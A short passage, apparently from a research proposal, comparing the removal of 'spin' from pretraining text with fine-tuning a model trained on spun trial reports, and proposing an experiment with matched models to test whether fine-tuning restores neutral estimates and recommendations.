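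These changes would leave less spin for fine-tuning to remove, and less that could return afterward. But developers would have to repeat much or all of pretraining, whereas fine-tuning can take hours. To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could use the matched models proposed earlier. They could take the model trained on spun text, fine-tune it on correct labels for some of the trials, and check whether its estimates for the remaining trials, and its recommendations, then match those of the model trained on neutral text.
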